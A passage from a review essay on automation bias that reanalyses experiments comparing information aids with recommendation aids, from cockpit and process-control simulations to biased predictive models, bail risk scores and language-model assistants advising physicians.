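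The number of aids also affects the result. An experiment with two aids can produce only −1, 0 or +1, so a single significant difference gives the most extreme value possible. The same difference may give a less extreme value in an experiment with three or four aids, even if that experiment tested far more people.

### The overall results

The researchers averaged the values for each outcome, counting every experiment equally.

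| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the aid worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the aid broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (people's grasp of what is happening) | 11 | −0.29 |

More highly automated aids tended to improve performance and reduce work while they functioned, but to make performance worse once they stopped functioning. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying about trees, "the higher they are, the farther they fall."

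The benefit of a working aid is well established, since 12 of the 16 experiments gave a positive value and only one gave a negative value. The harm from losing the aid is less certain. The researchers report a probability of about 3% that chance would produce an average as low as −0.34, but they tested only for harm. A test for a difference in either direction gives about 6%. All but four of the experiments used students, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces.

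The researchers then looked for factors that might make the trade-off stronger. Six experiments compared aids that supported information with aids that supported action. Their averages were +0.68 for performance while the aid worked and −0.90 for performance after it broke down. The researchers found no clear influence from participants' expertise, the number of tasks they did at once or the way the displays presented the automation.

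They made these comparisons after collecting the data, without having predicted which factor would matter. When researchers examine several factors in a small set of experiments, one may stand out by chance. The meta-analysis alone therefore could not confirm the boundary, but the boundary was a good hypothesis to test in new experiments.

### The two experiments behind the −0.90

Half of the 18 experiments did not measure performance after a breakdown at all. The meta-analysis lists the values for each experiment, and anyone can use them to check which ones contributed to the −0.90. The nine values for performance after a breakdown average

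(−1 − 0.837 − 0.816 − 0.408 − 0.333 + 0 + 0 + 0.025 + 0.333) / 9 = −0.337.

This matches the published average. The same nine values also reproduce the published test statistic, so they are almost certainly the right ones.

Only two of the nine come from the six experiments that crossed the boundary. They are the −0.816 from the original AutoCAMS experiment and the −1 from the later one with sleep-deprived students. Their average is −0.91, almost exactly the published −0.90. The other seven average only −0.17, which is not reliably different from zero. (The figure for working aids is harder to reproduce. The six values average +0.74, against the published +0.68, but the difference has no bearing on the boundary.)

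The evidence for the boundary comes from 74 engineering students who used aids in one laboratory's simulation. In the original experiment, the drop appeared only with the aid that also carried out the repair. The sleep-loss experiment compared a diagnosis aid with an acting aid and had no group that received only a recommendation, so its value of −1 could reflect lost practice at choosing actions, carrying them out, or both.

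The original experiment is the only one in this set that directly tested the researchers' proposed boundary between diagnosing a problem and recommending an action. It compared a diagnosis alone with a diagnosis plus advice. The groups did equally well, but they were too small to rule out some loss of skill from recommendations. The results of both experiments fit a boundary between recommending an action and carrying it out at least as well as they fit the proposed one.

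An older experiment by Lorenz and colleagues gives the proposed boundary some support. It compared three aids, and people who had used the advisory aid coped worse with a breakdown than those who had used the most automated one. The experiment's value in the meta-analysis is −0.33. The simplest pattern that fits both results is that people who had used only the guide to fault-finding coped best. Performance would then have fallen when the aid began to give a diagnosis and advice, and partly recovered when it also acted. But either the diagnosis or the advice could have caused the fall, and the researchers did not include this experiment among the six.

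They explain the boundary by the generation effect, the finding that people remember something better if they produce it themselves than if they are given it. Someone who has to choose an action would then understand the system better and be better prepared to take over. This is plausible, but users of the AutoCAMS advice aid read what to do from a list and still improved at controlling the oxygen by hand. They carried out the steps themselves, which may have been enough.

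The researchers advise anyone seriously concerned about breakdowns to keep people involved in both choosing actions and carrying them out. The AutoCAMS results support keeping people involved in carrying out actions, but they give designers much less reason to withhold a recommendation that the operator would still have to carry out.

### Where the meta-analysis counted wrong advice

The −0.90 figure applies to loss of the aid. The researchers treated following wrong advice as a measure of situation awareness, reasoning that people who follow it have not realised that the aid made a mistake. They combined these errors with questionnaires and with tests of what people knew about the system. The situation awareness average of −0.29 therefore does not measure how often wrong aids misled people.

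Three of the six experiments that crossed the boundary have a value for situation awareness. Two of the values are zero and the third is −0.71, for an average of −0.24. These three experiments therefore show no sign of the sharp drop at the boundary on this outcome.

Even the −0.71 doesn't reflect a difference between kinds of aid. It comes from the original AutoCAMS experiment, where the unaided group (rank zero) did better on the misdiagnosed fault than the three aided groups, which tied. Four conditions make six pairs, so

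τ = −3 / √(6 × 3) ≈ −0.71.

If one leaves out the unaided group, no difference remains.

Most of the evidence that wrong recommendations do more harm comes from the experiments on aircraft identification, icing and targeting. In the meta-analysis, these experiments contribute to the averages for performance while the aid worked, and the targeting experiment also contributes to the average for workload. They supply no data on situation awareness or on performance after a breakdown. The meta-analysis therefore leaves out the strongest evidence for a claim that readers might easily think it supports.

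We can partly fill the gap by applying the researchers' method to the results for wrong output. The table compares only the aided groups, and we treat the reported differences as significant.

| Experiment | Result when the aid was wrong | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft identification | Both groups with a recommendation did worse than the status group | −0.82 |
| In-flight icing | The command display did worse than the status display | −1 |
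| Targeting, 80% reliable | All three decision aids did worse than the information aid | −0.71 |
| AutoCAMS, original | No significant difference | 0 |
| AutoCAMS, sleep loss | No significant difference | 0 |

The average is about −0.50, which favours the claim, but small choices change it a lot. In the targeting task, both kinds of aid also did harm at 60% reliability. Treating that result as a tie and using it instead of the 80% result changes the average to −0.36. The meta-analysis also left out the visual-search experiment in which wrong location cues caused the larger drop. Adding that experiment to the original five, with a value of +1, changes the average to −0.25.

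The icing, targeting and visual-search results also rely partly on the right-to-wrong drop, and averaging tau values can't separate out the benefit of correct output. The pooled evidence therefore points towards greater harm from wrong recommendations than from wrong information, but how strongly it does so depends on a few experiments. It doesn't show how many more people a wrong recommendation would mislead.

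### A robotic arm

Researchers still cite the meta-analysis as evidence that more automation reduces people's awareness and makes them worse at recovering from failures, including in recent work on factories that shift tasks between people and machines. A new experiment could test this more directly by comparing aids that differ in only one function and separately measuring how people respond to each kind of failure.

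Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014, *Human Factors*) tested automation for a simulated robotic arm of the kind used in space. Thirty-six people moved the arm to set positions with help from two systems, one that recommended camera views and one that controlled the arm's path. More automation improved performance and reduced workload while it worked reliably, but had severe consequences when it failed. Li and colleagues recommend an intermediate amount of automation, which still helps in routine work and makes a catastrophic failure less likely.

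This is very probably not independent support for the meta-analysis, which already includes an unpublished experiment on robotic arm control by the same four researchers. That experiment has the highest possible value for performance while the aid worked (+1) and the lowest possible value for situation awareness (−1). Anyone who cites the published paper as a later confirmation is therefore likely to be counting the same people twice. The meta-analysis gives the experiment no value for performance by hand after a breakdown, and doesn't count it among the six that crossed the boundary.

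The failures also differed from wrong recommendations. In some scenarios, the system controlling the arm's path failed, and in others a system for avoiding hazards failed, but the camera recommendations did not. The experiment is therefore a good reason to be careful about letting a machine steer, but it provides little evidence on whether wrong advice about where to steer would do more harm than wrong information about where the arm is.

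### Submarine tracking

*Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022) addresses the uncertainty about recommending and acting by directly comparing automation that recommended actions with automation that carried them out. Participants tracked other vessels on a simulated submarine display and classified each one from its position and heading.

The researchers measured how well people detected an automation failure separately from how well they worked by hand afterwards. This is a clear improvement on the meta-analysis, which had combined missed failures with other signs of poor awareness.

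But both kinds of automation in this experiment are decision automation. Comparing them can help show whether people start to lose skill when the aid recommends an action or only when it acts for them. Testing whether recommendations are more harmful than information also requires a group whose aid only describes the vessels, and the aid in every group must give some false output that people could follow.

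### Checking an aid at a height of 70 metres

In most laboratory experiments, people lose little by following a wrong aid, so they might check a recommendation less than they would if their safety depended on it. Two researchers designed a virtual reality experiment to examine this. It measured how much people checked each kind of aid when a mistake could make them fall.

The 65 participants repaired a fictional communications mast on another planet. They worked from a capsule half a metre above the ground in some blocks and 70 metres in others. To reach the mast, they had to walk across a ramp that certain atmospheric conditions could damage. They could open four readings to identify the condition, and then had to apply the right protective coating. If they chose wrongly and didn't turn back in time, the ramp broke and they saw themselves fall.

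The information aid reported whether the atmosphere was abnormal and narrowed six possible harmful conditions to three. The decision aid identified the exact condition and showed which liquids to mix for the coating. Both aids were always right, but the researchers told participants only that the aids were very reliable and asked them to check.

| | Information aid | Decision aid |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per trial, half a metre up | 54.2 seconds | 38.7 seconds |
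| Average time per trial, 70 metres up | 55.9 seconds | 42.6 seconds |

People with the decision aid worked faster and made more correct diagnoses, but they opened fewer of the readings needed to confirm the condition. Near the ground, the difference in readings opened was 0.94 standard deviations, so the average user of the information aid opened more than about 83% of decision-aid users did. At 70 metres, the difference was 0.69 standard deviations, which lowers that share to about 75%.

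The researchers had expected the gap to disappear at the greater height. It became smaller because people with the decision aid checked more, while people with the information aid checked about as much as before. Experiments with nothing at stake may therefore exaggerate how much a recommendation discourages checking, but on this evidence, personal danger doesn't remove the effect. (The danger was simulated, and people found the height less frightening as the experiment went on.)

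As in the second AutoCAMS experiment, people's trust ratings didn't match how much they checked. Early in the experiment, users of the decision aid gave it lower trust ratings than users of the information aid gave theirs, yet they checked less. By the end, the two groups' ratings were similar, and users of the decision aid were checking even less than at the start.

The comparison of how much people checked is not entirely fair, though. When the atmosphere was abnormal, people with the information aid had to open at least two readings to choose among the three remaining conditions, however much they trusted the aid, while people with the decision aid could finish without opening any. Much of the difference may come from the information aid's incomplete answer. If both aids had named the exact condition, adding a recommendation might have made no difference. It didn't reduce checking in the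 original AutoCAMS experiment, where both aids named the exact fault.

Trials with a normal atmosphere would give a fairer comparison, because both aids then reported that nothing was wrong and people with either aid could skip the readings. If the group with the decision aid still checked less on those trials, the habit of receiving complete answers would be a more likely cause. The researchers analyzed all the trials together, so their results can't separate a general habit of not checking from the opportunity to skip a step.

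Excluding some participants may have hidden part of the effect. The researchers excluded three people who never checked the aid, despite the instructions. Those three had probably used the decision aid, because the task was barely possible with the information aid without opening some readings. If so, the exclusion removed the people most likely to follow a wrong recommendation and made the decision aid's users look more careful than they were.

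Neither aid ever made a mistake, so the experiment shows how many people might miss an error because they didn't check, but not how many an error would mislead. The two numbers could differ a lot, since most of the people misled in the original AutoCAMS experiment had checked fully. Ending the virtual-reality experiment with one false diagnosis, the same for both aids, would have shown whether the people who checked less were also misled more often.

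## Predictive AI that describes a case or prescribes a response

The aids in the virtual-reality experiment were never wrong. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, by contrast, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) gave people a deliberately biased AI and varied how it worded its advice. The AI was a predictive system, which learns from past examples to classify new cases or estimate their risk. Designers can present such a prediction as a description of the case or as an instruction about what to do.

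### A flag or an instruction

The experiment ran online in 2021 with 438 clinicians and 516 lay people. Each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about a man in a mental-health emergency, then chose whether to send medical help or contact the police. The researchers advised them to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The summaries described the man as white or African-American, and some mentioned that he was Muslim.

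One group had no AI. The others saw output from GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers had trained to classify the calls. One version suggested calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men, and another treated all the men alike. Some groups saw the output as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") and others saw it as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

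The table shows how the man's identity affected the odds that people would call the police. A value of 1 means no difference, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| | No AI | Flag from the biased model | Instruction from the biased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: African-American against white | 0.84 | 1.12 | 1.54* |
| Clinicians: Muslim against religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 0.79 | 1.49* |
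| Lay people: African-American against white | 1.10 | 1.02 | 1.55* |
| Lay people: Muslim against religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 0.83 | 1.72* |

If clinicians sent the police to 40% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean sending them to about 51% of African-American men in the same situation. Instructions from the unbiased model produced no such disparity, so the harm came from combining a biased model with instructions.

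This is the closest modern match to the older comparison of status and command displays, because the same bias reached people in two forms and an unaided group provided a manual baseline. The researchers also assigned race and religion at random, so the same emergency appeared with every identity. A consistent difference in who got the police was therefore an error, even though nobody had to decide which response to each call was right. (The summaries stated the man's identity outright, which may have put people on their guard. Adam and colleagues accept that a name or an accent might have revealed some prejudice in the unaided group.)

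The published intervals allow a direct comparison of the groups, which is needed because finding an effect in one group and not in another doesn't prove that they differ. If the wording made no difference, a gap as large as the one for religion would occur about 3% of the time among clinicians and 0.3% among lay people. The gap for race is less certain. The corresponding figures are about 25% for clinicians and 7% for lay people, or about 3% with the two samples combined.

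### Did people use the flag at all?

The wording had a much clearer effect on how closely people followed the model. When the biased model's recommendation was to call the police, clinicians' odds of doing so were 2.8 times as high as when it was to send medical help. For lay people, the odds were 3.8 times as high. The biased model's flags had no detectable effect on either group.

That comparison slightly favours the flag, because people in the instruction groups always saw an instruction, for either the police or medical help, while people in the flag groups saw nothing when the model did not predict violence. If the two instructions had equally strong and opposite effects, the effect of each is the square root of the odds ratio, about 1.7 for clinicians and 2.0 for lay people. Both are still well above the effect of a flag.

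The flags had a weak effect even when they came from the unbiased model. They raised clinicians' odds of calling the police by a factor of 1.57, compared with 2.74 for an instruction. For lay people, the factor was 1.18 for flags, which could easily be chance, and 2.87 for instructions. Lay people therefore seem to have ignored the flags altogether. This protected them from the biased model but would also have kept them from benefiting from a good one. The experiment can't show how much benefit they would have missed, because the calls had no agreed right answers.

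Clinicians may have been more selective, since they followed the unbiased model's flags to some extent but didn't follow the biased model's flags at all. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model flagged so many calls that clinicians found it unreasonable. The difference between clinicians' responses to the two models is of borderline statistical significance.

The result differs from that of AutoCAMS, where adding advice to a false diagnosis made no clear difference. In AutoCAMS the diagnosis determined the repair, but someone who reads "risk of violence" still has to decide how much risk justifies sending the police. A description probably protects people better when they still have to make that kind of judgment.

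### Evidence without an answer

A single flag gives people little to reason with. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposed a fuller alternative called evaluative AI. The user chooses a hypothesis, and the program supplies evidence for and against it without necessarily recommending an answer. A doctor who suspects sepsis could ask for the evidence for and against that diagnosis, then do the same for internal bleeding. Miller hoped people would come to rely on the evidence instead of a recommendation.

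Early tests of giving people evidence without a recommendation had conflicting results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports two experiments that compared this approach with a recommendation plus an explanation, and with an explanation alone. People given evidence made more accurate decisions than people given a recommendation, and followed the AI less often when it was wrong. They also ignored it slightly more often when it was right, an expected drawback of withholding the answer. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no improvement over having no AI, or over other kinds of AI support.

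Showing evidence beside a recommendation can make people less likely to override it when it is wrong. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people overrode 29.1% of wrong recommendations when the program also displayed the outcomes it predicted, apparently a smaller share than when it did not. Overall accuracy was about 66% in every condition. The context that helped people in the surveillance-planning experiment showed them when to doubt the plan, whereas predicted outcomes come from the same model as the recommendation, so they are likely to support it even when it is wrong.

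### Emergency doctors with the facts in front of them

More recent experiments have tested specialists. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 surgeons, physicians and other trauma staff to decide whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each watched 12 simulated cases under time pressure. In three cases, they had no AI. In another three, a display collected the vital signs and examination findings as a voice reported them. In the remaining six, the display also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation for each treatment after the report ended. The recommendations were right 75% of the time, and the researchers put the wrong ones in borderline cases.

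The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with the recommendation as with no AI. With the information display, they were 1.26 times as high as with no AI, a difference that could be due to chance. In the direct comparison between the two displays, the odds were 1.44 times as high with the recommendation, with a 95% interval from 0.96 to 2.14. This is the best estimate here of how much withholding a recommendation lowers the odds of a correct decision, and it is compatible with no effect.

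Even that estimate may be too high, because some of the recommendation's apparent benefit probably came from chance or from differences between the cases. Answers that people settled on before the recommendation appeared were right 64% of the time in cases with recommendations and 55% of the time in cases with information only, although the displays were the same up to that point. Some people later changed a wrong answer, which raised the 64% figure by removing that answer from the count, but too few did so to explain the whole gap.

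The wrong recommendations did surprisingly little damage. In 71 decisions, a wrong recommendation appeared while the person was still working on the case, and 36 of those decisions (51%) were right. Unaided accuracy was about 56% across all cases and presumably lower on borderline ones, so the shortfall was small and may have been zero. Of the 31 times someone already had the right answer, they switched to the wrong one only twice.

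Correct recommendations didn't change many minds either. People switched to the right choice in 15 of the 66 decisions they had first got wrong. They had often made up their minds after hearing only the vital signs, so the recommendation mostly served as a late second opinion. This fits the suggestion from the flight-planning experiments that a proposal does less harm once people have a plan of their own. The experiment provides little evidence about recommendations that are on the screen from the start. The findings on the display were accurate, so it also didn't test the effect of false information.

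### A wrong treatment close to the right one

The most direct advice worked best in the experiment with the widest choice of actions. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested 228 US critical-care physicians on up to six difficult sepsis cases. They decided how much fluid to give over the next four hours and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure, choosing from a grid of 14 to 16 combinations of fluid and drugs for each case. A panel of five experts had already rated every treatment without seeing the AI's output, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case.

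Each physician saw one kind of AI advice on all but one case, which they decided unaided.

| | Chose an optimal treatment | Expected result of always following the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given a single recommendation did significantly better than those given a list of options to avoid. No group differed significantly from the unaided baseline, although the single-recommendation group came close to doing so. All three displays concern what to do, which makes them decision automation, so the experiment can't show how a wrong recommendation compares with wrong information. The result is evidence against the broader idea that less directive advice is safer.

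The advice was poor because the researchers had chosen cases that were hard for the AI. In records of 6,928 past patients, its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the original doctors' decisions. That advantage disappeared among patients with many abnormal readings or widely differing plausible treatments. An aid's overall record can therefore be a poor guide to its performance on the cases where doctors most want help.

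Physicians copied some of the bad advice. They chose the recommended treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor. They may also have adjusted the advice. With a poor recommendation, 38.8% chose a treatment one step away on the grid, up from 25.5% without AI, and these neighbouring treatments were far more likely to be optimal than more distant ones. The increase in neighbouring choices could be due to chance, and the researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, so adjustment is plausible but still needs its own test.

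The number of possible responses may greatly affect how much harm a wrong recommendation does. A poor sepsis recommendation can still point to the right part of the grid, so someone who partly follows it may do well. In the icing task, the two recoveries were opposites, so a pilot gained nothing by following a wrong command. Experiments with two choices may therefore overstate the harm of wrong recommendations in work where people can partly follow them.

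The lists did not encourage the independent thinking the researchers had expected. When the options to consider were poor, physicians chose one of them 17.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% for unaided physicians. When the AI warned against a good treatment, the share choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Sivaraman and colleagues think a single recommendation let physicians give the patient more attention and prompted them to reconsider the case. Only seven physicians wrote that the AI had made them think again, but five of them had received a single recommendation.

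### When the diagnosis is the answer

A radiologist has to report a finding from a scan, so a program that proposes the finding supplies the radiologist's answer and works like a recommendation. The same finding is information to the surgeon who receives the report. A program that only marks a spot on the image leaves more to the radiologist, who must still decide what the spot is.

Even a mark on a scan can mislead the person reading it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. Where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of scans as unremarkable without the marks but only 23.3% with them. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for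 very experienced readers. Each level of experience had only three readers, so these figures are rough.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an older mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions misled even experts. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, and each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. Inexperienced readers were accurate 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy was 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures don't show how either group compared with radiologists reading without suggestions.

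The two experiments used different images, readers and measures, so comparing them does not show that experts can resist a mark but not a category. An experiment with X-rays of arms and hands came closer to a direct comparison. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, asked 94 radiographers and students for a diagnosis, then showed them a heatmap of the areas the AI had relied on, and finally the AI's diagnosis with its confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback improved accuracy except when the AI was wrong or when students read an X-ray that showed an abnormality.

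Everyone saw the heatmap before the diagnosis, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the diagnosis from the effect of having already looked again. A fairer test would give half the readers a false mark alone and the other half the same mark with a diagnosis.

### Judges who already had the risk score

The only evidence here from real decisions comes from Kentucky, where judges received predictions for some time before the state added recommendations. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses this change to estimate the effect of the recommendations separately from that of the predictions.

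After an arrest, a court officer called a judge, who decided within a few minutes whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail. The officer could tell the judge whether a points system rated the defendant's risk of being rearrested or missing court as low, moderate or high. From June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The points system stayed the same, and judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

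Albright compared about 131,000 cases before and after the change, including cases just above and below the line between moderate and high risk. Release without money bail became about 50% more common among low- and moderate-risk defendants. Part of that increase may have come from the law's requirement that judges consider the risk level, which they had previously not done in about a fifth of decisions. After allowing for this, she estimates that the recommendation increased release without money bail by 30–40% in cases near the line.

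Her explanation concerns blame. In a simplified version of her model, a judge demands money bail when

*P*<sub>m</sub>*C*<sub>m</sub> > *P*<sub>d</sub>*C*<sub>d</sub>,

where *P*<sub>m</sub> is the chance that a released defendant misbehaves, *C*<sub>m</sub> is what that would cost the judge in criticism, *P*<sub>d</sub> is the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and *C*<sub>d</sub> is the cost to the judge of jailing someone. A recommendation to release lowers *C*<sub>m</sub>, because the judge can point to the law if things go wrong. Suppose *P*<sub>m</sub> is 20%, *P*<sub>d</sub> is 50% and *C*<sub>d</sub> is 3. With *C*<sub>m</sub> at 10, the judge demands money (2 against 1.5). If the recommendation cuts *C*<sub>m</sub> to 6, the same judge with the same prediction releases the defendant (1.2 against 1.5).

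The results fit this model but don't prove it, since judges might also have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature. They also don't show whether the decisions got better or worse. They therefore support only one part of the case against recommendations, which is that adding one changes what professionals do even when they already have the information it is based on.

Other research on courts has found smaller effects. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) concluded that reforms using risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges differed enormously in how closely they followed the tools. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review, likewise finds at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. These findings are compatible with Albright's, because she measured the terms of the first bail decision,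 which a later one can replace, not the number of people in jail. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a randomised trial in Utah to compare judges alone, judges with a risk assessment and the assessment alone. That comparison can show whether the tool is worth having, but not whether it should give only a score or also recommend a decision.

Kentucky's recommendation also depended on a cutoff that the prediction could not determine. Before the law, judges released 32% of defendants without money bail. The recommendation covered the 90% who scored below 14 points, but a cutoff of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. An accurate prediction can therefore still lead to a wrong recommendation if the cutoff is wrong, and a judge who checks only the defendant's score would not discover that mistake.

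## Language-model assistants that recommend answers or actions

Kentucky added a recommendation to a risk score that judges already had, so a researcher could estimate the effect of each. Information and recommendations are seldom so easy to separate in replies from assistants built on language models, such as ChatGPT. A user asks one question and gets a paragraph that selects facts, interprets them and recommends what to do. The whole reply counts as decision automation, but most of it may be information, and one mistake can affect all of it.

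### How a missing fact becomes a recommendation

Suppose a doctor asks an assistant to summarise a long hospital record and suggest the next step. The patient has a fast pulse, falling blood pressure and a slight fever. The record also shows that the patient started a blood thinner five days ago, and that a night nurse saw black stools, a possible sign of bleeding in the gut. The assistant's reply does three things:

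- It selects the pulse, the blood pressure and the fever, and omits the blood thinner and the stools.
- It interprets the selected facts as probable sepsis.
- It recommends antibiotics and fluids.

The only error is in which facts the summary includes. Sepsis is a reasonable reading of the three facts it gives, and the treatment suits sepsis. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) describes how a clinical summary can change the meaning of a record while remaining fluent and largely accurate, and how a recommendation that depends on a patient's medication history lacks a necessary premise if nobody asked about that history.

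A doctor who compares the recommendation with the summary will find that they agree. In the icing and life-support experiments, the evidence against the aid came from other sources, such as the shaking of the controls or a flow meter. Here that evidence is in the original record, which the doctor hoped to avoid reading.

As a hypothetical example, suppose each step goes wrong in 5% of the replies that were sound up to that point. Out of 1,000 replies, about 50 would go wrong at selection, 48 at interpretation and 45 at recommendation. A doctor who checks perfectly whether each step follows from the one before would catch the 93 errors at interpretation and recommendation but miss all 50 at selection.

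Deleting the recommendation wouldn't help much in this case, since sepsis has a standard treatment.

The example also shows why it's hard to give such an assistant a single reliability figure, since every statement about the patient is true but the advice could be fatal. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that partly correct answers make over-reliance harder to measure.

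### Physicians given flawed diagnoses

Most of the recent experiments compare wrong recommendations with right ones. They can show that wrong advice misleads people, but not whether the same error would have done less harm if the assistant had given only information, without recommending an answer or action.

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Alongside their usual resources, they could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a model then available in ChatGPT. Half of the physicians got sound recommendations for all six cases, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of them.

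The physicians with sound advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with some flawed advice. The second figure averages flawed and sound cases. If both groups did equally well with sound advice, accuracy on the flawed cases was about

2 × 76.1% − 90.5% ≈ 62%,

which is 29 points lower. Even that may understate the effect on people who read the advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected nobody else, the drop among those who did was about 41 points.

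Both drops compare physicians' performance when the aid was wrong with their performance when it was right. The trial had no unaided group, so how much worse physicians did with wrong advice than they would have done on their own is unknown. The difference could be zero if they would have found the same cases just as hard without the aid.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a way to reduce the harm. In it, 72 physicians with AI training saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the group without these additions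 (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This resembles the benefit pilots got from a continually updated display of an icing aid's confidence. One advantage of the traffic light is that it doesn't depend on a single model's judgement. But language models may miss the same errors, and an error that all three miss would get a green light. Everyone in the trial received a recommendation, so the trial doesn't show whether a warning works better than withholding the recommendation.

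Other trials do include physicians without an assistant, but report how useful the assistant was overall. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several of them. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. In another, it improved decisions about patient care, but physicians took longer. Everett and colleagues (2026) found that an assistant improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. This is some evidence that the order matters less than the flight-planning results might suggest, at least for an assistant's average benefit, though a large effect on the few cases where the assistant was wrong may not show in an average.

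### The same physicians before and after the advice

A dermatology experiment can be used to measure the harm from both wrong recommendations and wrong information. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds, and could change their own. The researchers did not plant any of CORA's errors.

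Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. According to the published counts, physicians started with the wrong answer in 215 of the 736 decisions, and CORA was right in 171 of those and wrong in 44. CORA was also wrong in 48 decisions where the physician started with the right answer, so it gave wrong advice in 92 decisions (12.5%).

| | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Change |
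|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right (644 decisions) | 73.4% | 89.6% | +16.1 points |
| CORA wrong (92 decisions) | 52.2% | 33.7% | −18.5 points |

Physicians' accuracy was about 56 points lower when CORA's advice was wrong than when it was right. Only 18.5 of those points are a loss relative to working without CORA. Another 16 are the benefit of correct advice, and the remaining 21 arise because CORA tended to fail on questions that physicians also found hard. Reporting only the 56-point drop would have made wrong advice look three times as harmful as it was.

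CORA's advice clearly did more good than harm on these questions. With the same gains and losses, it would need to be right only about 53% of the time to break even, compared with about 83% for the icing aid. However, exam questions may make CORA look better than it is. The physicians had also committed to an answer before seeing its advice, and people who see the advice first might follow it more often.

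When the advice was wrong, these physicians gave up a right answer in 17 of 48 cases, compared with 2 of 31 for the trauma staff in the earlier experiment, possibly because CORA supplied sources that the physicians had to read before giving a final answer.

### When a source seems to support the answer

Citations should help people catch mistakes, since readers can compare an answer with its source. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians to judge whether each source supported CORA's answer, whether or not they thought the answer was right.

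Physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. Apparent support also raised their acceptance of correct advice from 34% to 77%. The physicians used the sources to judge CORA's advice rather than following it blindly, but the sources sometimes seemed to support wrong answers.

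The comparison was not randomised, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing might have read the source more generously. Something similar happened in the life-support experiments, where a few people remembered a flow reading as matching the false diagnosis. In both cases, the aid's output may have changed how people interpreted or remembered the evidence meant for checking it.

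*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment on general questions in which sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, whereas explanations made them rely more on right and wrong answers alike. The quality of the sources probably explains part of why this result is more reassuring than CORA's. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering experiment in which researchers had checked the sources for accuracy and people clicked on them only 22–28% of the time. Accurate sources can show people who open them that an answer is wrong, but sources the assistant chose itself may contain the same mistake.

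Warren and colleagues put the evidence on the same screen instead of behind links. Each of their 208 participants judged eight factual claims, given a language model's verdict and two documents they could open with a click. Participants mostly named the documents as the most useful part of the screen, whether the verdict was right or wrong. Those who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the documents.

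When the researchers first tried out the task, they asked people whether each claim was true, and people often read the documents and ignored the AI. To make them pay attention to it, the researchers added a time limit and asked whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research. A recommendation may therefore have little influence when documents are short and people have plenty of time. But the experiment can't show how much the AI's prediction added, because nobody was given the documents without it.

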